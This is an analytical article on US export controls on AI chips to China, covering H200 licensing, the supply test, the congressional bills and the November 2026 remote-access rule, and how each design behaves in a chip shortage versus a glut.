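Chinese companies have stockpiled chips several times. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four of them had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $4 billion of it for delivery in 2024. That October, before the 2024 deliveries were due, Washington banned exports of the model they had ordered to China. Reuters reported in 2024 that Huawei and others were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory ahead of American limits, which arrived that December. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in three months in early 2025. Nvidia's accounts support that figure, since the H20s it sold before the licence rule, those it could not ship, and the sales it expected to lose in the next quarter add up to $15.1 billion.

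When companies buy chips early because they expect a ban, sales overstate demand at first and understate it afterward. A company that uses 100 chips a quarter and orders 300 at once will order nothing for the next two quarters, whether or not the ban comes. The H20's poor sales in the autumn of 2025 may therefore be partly due to chips that Chinese companies had bought the previous winter, as well as to Beijing's warnings.

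### The H200s in Hong Kong

Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Some of those were probably phantom orders, since ten buyers who all feared a short buying window had good reason to order more than they needed. Few of the chips reached mainland China.

By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two unnamed people told Reuters. Together, the chips have about as much computing power as Epoch AI estimated for all of xAI at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong cannot power them. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 600,000 would draw more than 800 megawatts. The license conditions made the problem worse because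 most of the licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland.

It is unclear who owns this stock. In late 2025 Nvidia was quoting Chinese customers about $27,000 per H200, according to Reuters. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, and 600,000 chips would cost $16 billion. Kessler had said in July that very few had arrived, so most of the stock must have reached Hong Kong later. Yet Nvidia recorded far less than $16 billion of licensed sales. Either most of the chips still belonged to Nvidia, or they got there through other sellers, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

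Nvidia's total inventory rose from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July, but this does not settle the question because the company was also preparing to launch Rubin.

The idle chips would be valuable elsewhere. At the $5 an hour that SpaceX was asking for older H200s, 600,000 of them in constant use would bring in about $26 billion a year, before the cost of buildings and electricity, though renting out so many would push the price down. Hong Kong had a glut of H200s while mainland buyers were paying triple for them, so a single world price can be misleading when governments divide the market.

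### What Chinese labs had to work with

Domestic accelerators have filled only part of the gap. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. A 910C contains two dies and has roughly 80% of an H100's peak speed, so 1.6 million dies would provide about as much peak computing power as 640,000 H100s. This planned output is close to the computing power sitting unused in Hong Kong.

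Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, down from 5% in 2025. Huawei could therefore increase its output quickly and still fall further behind. Unofficial prices in late 2026 confirm that supply in China was well below demand.

Chinese labs rented much of their best compute abroad. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never licensed for China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that much of this training may have happened in data centres outside China. On 16 November 2026 the United States barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese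 customers remotely.

The new rule could matter more than the end of H200 sales. The investment bank Jefferies expects it to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Licensed sales to China at the pace of their best H200 quarter would have come to $9.6 billion a year, so on these numbers the chips bought for Chinese use abroad were worth about five or six times as much. Jefferies' forecast may include data centres that also serve other customers.

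Compute shortages have slowed some Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training while keeping Huawei's for serving customers. Tencent spent less on equipment in 2025 than it had planned because it could not get enough AI chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could put huge amounts of compute into research, while his team used most of its compute to meet customers' demand. When Anthropic ran short of compute that spring, it protected research instead.

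These delays have not clearly widened the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were still about four months behind the best closed models in 2026.

That steadiness has at least two explanations. Chinese labs may have made up for missing chips with better methods and by training on the output of stronger models, or they may have had access to more chips than the export rules suggest because they rented Blackwells abroad. Signs that they trained on Blackwells support the second explanation, but both are probably true. If the November rule works, the gap in 2027 and 2028 will be a better measure of how much chips matter, because fewer labs will be able to get around the limits.

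### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will keep needing them. They also argue that each H200 sold in China deprives Huawei of revenue and experience it would have used to improve its next chip. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Opponents reply that chips are the input China lacks most, and that each one sold gives Chinese labs more compute to catch up with American labs.

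Much of the dispute comes down to whether factories or customers limit Huawei's sales. Suppose that Chinese firms can make 400 units of compute a year, that Nvidia offers 300, and that buyers take Nvidia's chips first:

| Chinese demand | Domestic sales without Nvidia | Domestic sales with Nvidia | China's total without Nvidia | China's total with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 700 |
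| 500 | 400 | 200 | 400 | 500 |

When demand in China is far above supply, Nvidia's chips take no sales from Huawei, and all of them add to China's compute. When demand is only slightly above domestic output, two thirds of Nvidia's chips displace Chinese ones. Prices in 2026 indicate that China is in the first case, which supports the argument against sales in the short run.

The supporters' argument is stronger over a longer period. A Chinese chipmaker deciding today how much to build for 2028 faces its own newsvendor problem. If Nvidia might return with better chips, the firm risks idle factories and has reason to build less. Beijing seems to share this view. It held back H200s that Chinese companies wanted, and The Information reported that Beijing wanted the few it let in to be used for training, with domestic chips serving customers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University,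 told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than rely on better Nvidia hardware.

But Beijing's caution also makes it harder for American sales to create dependence, because Chinese companies cannot come to depend on chips they are not allowed to buy. Sales that stop and start every few months are also a poor way to create dependence, because any company that expects another ban will keep a second supplier. DeepSeek, for example, tried to train on Huawei's chips, though its return to Nvidia shows how hard it still was to switch.

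Orders in 2026 show that Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia. According to Reuters, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that meets the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times the value of the licensed sales in the quarter to October. These figures count orders rather than deliveries, and some may be phantom orders because the market is rationed. If the cards arrive and companies use them to serve customers, the cards will compete with domestic chips more directly than the H200s did.

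The same purchases are weak evidence of whether sales slow Huawei down. By the estimate above, Nvidia sold China about 89,000 licensed H200s in the only quarter with substantial sales, compared with the 600,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei planned for the year. That is too few to have taken many customers from Huawei while it could sell every chip it made. According to James's headline, domestic chips have cornered the Chinese market, but they did so behind a barrier that kept out most of the competition.

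## Export rules that depend on how scarce chips are

The licences that let Nvidia sell H200s to China in 2026 required the company to certify that the sales would not make American customers wait longer for chips. This kind of supply test ties an export rule to the state of the chip market, so a sale that fails the test during a shortage can pass when chips are plentiful.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

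The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, used to presume that it would refuse applications to send chips as powerful as the H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has judged each application separately since 15 January 2026, as long as the chip stays under two limits.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP), its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, must be below 21,000. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, must also be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200, an early Blackwell chip, does 4,500 trillion and has a TPP of 36,000, so the bureau still presumes that it will refuse a licence.

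The rule also caps a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what it has shipped for use in the United States since the chip's launch, measured in TPP. IFP estimates that this allows about 787,500 H200s, while CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates 850,000. Both start from roughly two million H200s sold worldwide, but IFP assumes 75% stayed in the United States and CNAS assumes 85%. The cap hardly rises any more because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. It has not limited shipments so far, because Beijing let in far fewer chips than Washington allowed.

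The supply test requires the exporter to show that filling the Chinese order will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". The exporter must also show that the Chinese order will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

The test's wording on lead times weakens it, because long waits are normal in a shortage. If the baseline is the wait for H100 servers in 2023, an American customer who waits a year does not count as delayed. The test also ignores price, so an exporter could charge Chinese buyers less than American ones. It protects only chips for use in the United States, so a sale that takes chips from an ally passes, as CNAS points out.

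Other conditions concern security. The chips may not go to military users, the buyer must describe how it screens its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment. The day after the bureau issued the rule, President Trump put a 25% import tariff on the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X. CNAS explains that the tariff works as an export fee because the chips must enter the United States for testing.

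CNAS concluded in January that exporters could not credibly meet the supply test while TSMC and the memory makers had sold all their capacity. The administration had still approved ten Chinese buyers by May, when the shortage was severe. It may have reasoned that the chips would come from Nvidia's existing stock, or accepted the certificates without much checking. The rule contains no method for applying the test, so outsiders cannot tell which.

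### The bills in Congress

The idea of a supply test came from Congress. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, proposed by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, as part of the annual defence bill. It would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China, but it was not in the final version of the bill. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which reprints a statement from Banks's office, credits the proposal with shaping the January rule.

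Banks's newer proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. For weaker chips like the H200, it would keep individual licences and put the supply test into law:

| | January 2026 rule | GAIN AI Act | AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Presumption of refusal | Export only after American buyers have had first refusal | Banned for 18 months |
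| H200-class chips | Individual licences, with a volume cap and a supply test | Export only after American buyers have had first refusal | Individual licences, with a supply test |
| Who vouches for American supply | The exporter, to the Commerce Department | American buyers, by buying or declining | The Commerce Department, to Congress |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Dropped in 2025 | Cleared to join the defence bill, not yet law |

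If the Commerce Department had to certify to Congress, the department rather than the exporter would have to answer for a false certificate. An exporter has a commercial interest in a favourable answer, while the department would have to explain any error to the committees that oversee it. Congress would also get 30 days to block some licences, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

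In July the Senate's defence committee included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, and the House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the leaders needed and that they expected to publish the combined bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

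Two other chip bills would go into the same package. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

### When a sale to China takes chips from American buyers

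The January rule has no method for applying the supply test, so IFP proposed one in March 2026. IFP's method treats chips already in stock differently from chips not yet made.

Selling a chip from stock to a Chinese buyer reduces American supply if an American customer would have bought it at the same price but could not get it. The public evidence on the H200 is mixed. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold at the end of 2025, when its customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells, so few Americans seemed to want to buy H200s. But the typical rent for an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during that year. Companies wanted to use H200s but not to buy them, perhaps because owners with limited electricity get more computing from newer chips.

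Prices also do not show whether a customer missed out on chips. Nvidia reportedly offered H200s to Chinese customers for $27,000, while American online sellers asked $30,000 to $34,000 and some large customers paid only $17,000 to $19,000. The Chinese price was less than a small American buyer would pay, but about 50% more than those large customers paid. Only Nvidia's private order books could show who missed out, so IFP wants the bureau to demand them.

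For new chips, IFP finds that a sale takes capacity from American customers when three conditions hold:

1. The Chinese order and American orders need at least one of the same manufacturing inputs.
2. At least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
3. The inputs would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

All three conditions held for the H200 in early 2026. On the first, TSMC makes the H200 on a 4 nm process that shares 85–90% of its machines with the 3 nm lines, and the chip needs HBM and advanced packaging like any other accelerator. On the second, all three memory makers had sold their HBM for the year, and Micron could fill only half to two thirds of what its customers wanted. The best evidence for the third is Nvidia's decision that March to move TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin.

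The effect of exporting a chip also depends on how directly it competes with other chips for memory. The H200 and the Blackwell B200 use the same kind of memory stack, eight layers high, so Nvidia can move a stack from one to the other without asking its suppliers to change anything. Rubin uses the next generation, HBM4, so an H200 order slows Rubin only if memory makers change what they produce, which takes months. A short run of H200s would mostly reduce the supply of Blackwells to American customers, while years of H200 production would also reduce their supply of Rubins.

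### Six stacks against eight

IFP measures the loss by counting memory stacks. An H200 has six and a B200 has eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would supply 75,000 B200s:

| | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stacks per chip | 6 | 8 |
| Chips from 600,000 stacks | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second, per chip | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Total, in millions | 198 | 338 |

The B200s would have had about 1.7 times the performance of the H200s (338 ÷ 198), so the United States would lose 1.7 units of computing for every unit that China gained. IFP puts the ratio at nearly 2 for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3, and at about 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200.

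Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s in the first months of 2026. By one estimate, the memory in them could have gone into up to 187,500 B200s for American customers. Hardly any H200s had reached mainland China by July, so for months labs in both countries got little use from that memory.

IFP describes these ratios as maximums, because they assume that memory makers cannot produce any more and that every lost B200 would have gone to an American customer. The result changes a good deal if some of the memory would have gone elsewhere:

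| Share of the memory that would have gone into American B200s | American B200s lost per 100,000 H200s | American loss for each unit China gains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 56,250 | 1.3 |
| 59% | 44,000 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 18,750 | 0.4 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The 75% row may be the most realistic for a shortage, because IFP estimates that the United States holds about 75% of the world's AI compute. On that assumption, the United States still loses more than China gains, and other countries bear the rest of the loss.

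The ratio of performance lost to performance gained by China also depends on memory being the scarcest input. A B200 contains two large processor dies and an H200 only one, so if wafers were the limit, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s, and the ratio would be only about 1.1. In 2026 both memory and advanced wafers were short, so the true ratio for B200s was probably between 1.1 and 1.7, before allowing for other countries.

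### The test in a glut

When supply loosens, the conditions fail at different times:

| Condition | Shortage | Memory scarce, other inputs easing | Glut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American orders share an input | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| A shared input is scarce | Holds | Holds, because of memory | Fails |
| The input would otherwise serve American customers | Holds | Mostly holds | Fails, because it would stay idle |
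| An American buyer wants a chip in stock at the Chinese price and cannot get it | Unclear | Less likely | Fails, unless Chinese buyers get a discount |

The chips share inputs for engineering reasons, so changes in the market don't affect that condition. The other conditions depend on demand, and a shortage of one input is enough for them to remain met. In late 2026 rents for small clusters were falling, but TrendForce still expected DRAM to be in short supply throughout 2027. An official who relied on rents would have concluded too early that exports no longer hurt American buyers, because rents reflect how scarce finished chips are, and the test depends partly on the supply of inputs for new ones.

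Supply can also change between the licence application and delivery. Large customers reserve TSMC's capacity two to three years ahead, so an application that passes the test during a glut could cover chips that arrive in the next shortage. The January rule requires exporters to certify supply when they apply, so they have to rely on a forecast.

In a full glut, the argument that exports leave American labs short of chips no longer applies. The two remaining economic effects give little support to a ban. Exports would keep chip prices higher for American labs, but they would also keep factories busy, which makes manufacturers less likely to cut investment and cause another shortage.

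The case for a ban is then almost entirely about security. CNAS calculates that the cap would let China buy computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s, more than twice what its own factories were likely to make in 2026. Chinese chip buyers include companies that supply the military. CNAS cites a study in which nearly three quarters of the firms that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian companies with no declared state ownership.

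The security argument for restricting chip exports applies in both a shortage and a glut, but each exported chip reduces the American lead by less in a glut. In a shortage, by IFP's maximum estimate, an H200 sold to China adds one unit of computing there and removes 1.7 units in the United States, narrowing the gap by 2.7 units. In a glut, the sale takes no computing away from the United States, so the gap narrows by one unit. But sellers with unsold stock would want to export many more chips, and three times the exports in a glut would narrow the gap by more than the original number did in the shortage. A supply test would lift the restrictions when Nvidia had the most chips to sell.

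### What Nvidia and other critics object to

Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, arguing that the bill would solve a nonexistent problem because Nvidia never deprived American customers to serve others. Its unsold H200s fit that claim, but its new production in early 2026 fits it less well, because Nvidia could move capacity from the H200 to Rubin only if the two competed for it.

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the Trump administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wanted Congress to pass the bill without them and argued that they would harm the American chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). The harm depends on how much Nvidia could otherwise sell. Its licensed sales to China have been a tiny part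 of its revenue, but it might sell far more Blackwell chips there if Washington and Beijing allowed it.

Nvidia's position had softened by December. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November and was back in the post by the end of the month. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and challenged Huang over his apparent support for the new one. Nvidia now has less to lose by supporting it, because the company has already told investors to expect no revenue from China.

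A more practical objection is that exporters cannot know whether what they must certify is true. Nvidia knows its own orders, but only TSMC and the memory makers know what they would otherwise do with the capacity used for an H200 order. IFP accepts this and suggests that the bureau question those suppliers directly. But the suppliers are foreign companies with their own commercial interests, and their answers would be guesses about a hypothetical.

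The test is also broad, covering every chip made on an advanced process, including those in phones and games consoles. A strict official could therefore refuse an H200 licence because the wafers could have been used for iPhones instead. In a shortage, that would amount to a ban, even when American labs lost nothing.

Beijing objects for different reasons. When the chip measures entered the defence bill in July, it called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's case for selling the H200 was that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as Jeffrey Kessler of the bureau put it. That argument is about dependence on American technology, and a chip shortage would make it neither stronger nor weaker.

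### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The January rule governs chips that go to China, but Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. According to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), data centres full of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia served Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which was legal at the time. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written to stop this.

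Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who ships advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, and it applies wherever the data centre is.

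Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, enough to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a frontier one. The rule adds linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's chips across them. Sites that do not share work count separately, so a Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many sites. Those chips would be useful for serving customers but not for a large training run.

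Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments, and so are systems that recommend products or posts to users, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). In Singapore, the exemption for US companies favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local operators.

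Data centres that already provided that much compute to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest in a shortage, when an operator cannot easily replace the chips it would lose. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over some of the rule's claims about whether past rentals were legal.

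The rule frees compute in two ways. Operators that lose Chinese tenants must find new ones for chips already running, and they will probably cut rents because most have debts to pay. SemiAnalysis expects 300 megawatts to need new tenants, which would suit labs that want capacity quickly and can use sites in South-East Asia. Nvidia can also sell other buyers some of the chips it would have shipped to such data centres in 2027.

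Whether those buyers exist depends on how scarce chips are. In a shortage, American labs would take nearly all the freed chips, so the rule would add about as much to their compute as it took from Chinese labs. In a glut, the rule would still hurt Chinese labs, but the freed chips would sit idle and their operators could go bankrupt. Jefferies forecasts that the rule will cost Nvidia at least $44 billion in revenue next year, which implies that other buyers will not take all the chips. If the shortage were as severe as in early 2026, Nvidia should lose almost no revenue.

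### How the designs hold up

Some export rules restrict China's compute whatever the state of the market, while others depend on scarcity:

| Design | In a shortage | In a glut |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance limit | Keeps out the best chips, and the seller has other customers for them | Keeps out the best chips, but buyers can get more weak ones cheaply |
| Volume cap | May allow sales that hurt domestic buyers | Limits sales even when domestic buyers lose nothing |
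| Supply test | Blocks most new production, if officials enforce it | Blocks almost nothing |
| First refusal for domestic buyers | Domestic buyers take the chips | Domestic buyers decline, and the chips go abroad |
| Limits on memory exports | Hold back China's own chip production at little cost to memory makers | Hold back Chinese production, but memory makers lose sales they need |
| Chip location checks | Catch smuggling, which high prices encourage | Still useful while a ban keeps prices high in China |

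Fixed performance limits are the easiest to enforce, because a laboratory can measure a chip's performance. But they restrict each chip, not the number of chips. About 2.3 H200s have the peak speed of one B200, so a buyer with enough money, electricity and space can make up much of the difference by buying more chips. A fixed limit also becomes stricter over time as the best chips improve, unless officials raise it.

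The cap limits the total, but half of American sales is a generous amount. If China bought its full allowance of a chip, it would own a third of all the units in the two countries. Because little American demand for the H200 remains, the cap is now nearly a fixed number. If the US government applied the same formula to Blackwell while American companies were still buying it, the allowance would grow with their purchases.

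With a right of first refusal, American buyers show whether they want a chip by buying it, which avoids the hardest question in the supply test. But the right does not cover the factory capacity used to make new chips unless buyers can also claim future production. It also encourages phantom orders, such as those an American company might place to keep chips from a Chinese rival. A nonrefundable deposit would discourage these orders.

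The 25% tariff has a similar effect without any certificate. If Nvidia bears the tariff on a $27,000 chip, it keeps $20,250, so it earns more by selling to any American buyer who pays more than that. American buyers would outbid China in a shortage, but when chips are plentiful Nvidia would sell to China and pay the tariff, which would then do nothing for security.

Limits on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China restrict how many AI chips its own factories can make. According to CNAS, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make only 300,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026 because it could not get enough HBM. Bloomberg reported that Huawei had planned to make twice that many. But licensed exports of H200 chips to China partly undo this control, since each one contains six stacks of HBM.

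Location checks make the other rules harder to evade, though they don't limit exports by themselves. Huang acknowledged at the December hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. CNAS warns that a military user could still reach a tracked chip through the cloud, so the remote-access rule depends on operators knowing who their customers are.

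The AI OVERWATCH Act combines a fixed-term ban for the best chips with a supply test for weaker ones, so its protection would vary over time. If it became law in December 2026, the ban would end in about June 2028, when TSMC expects several new 3 nm factories to be open or opening. If those factories caused a glut, the supply test would stop blocking H200-class sales at about the same time. The presumption of refusal would still cover Blackwells, but the administration wrote that rule and could change it without Congress, as it did for the H200.
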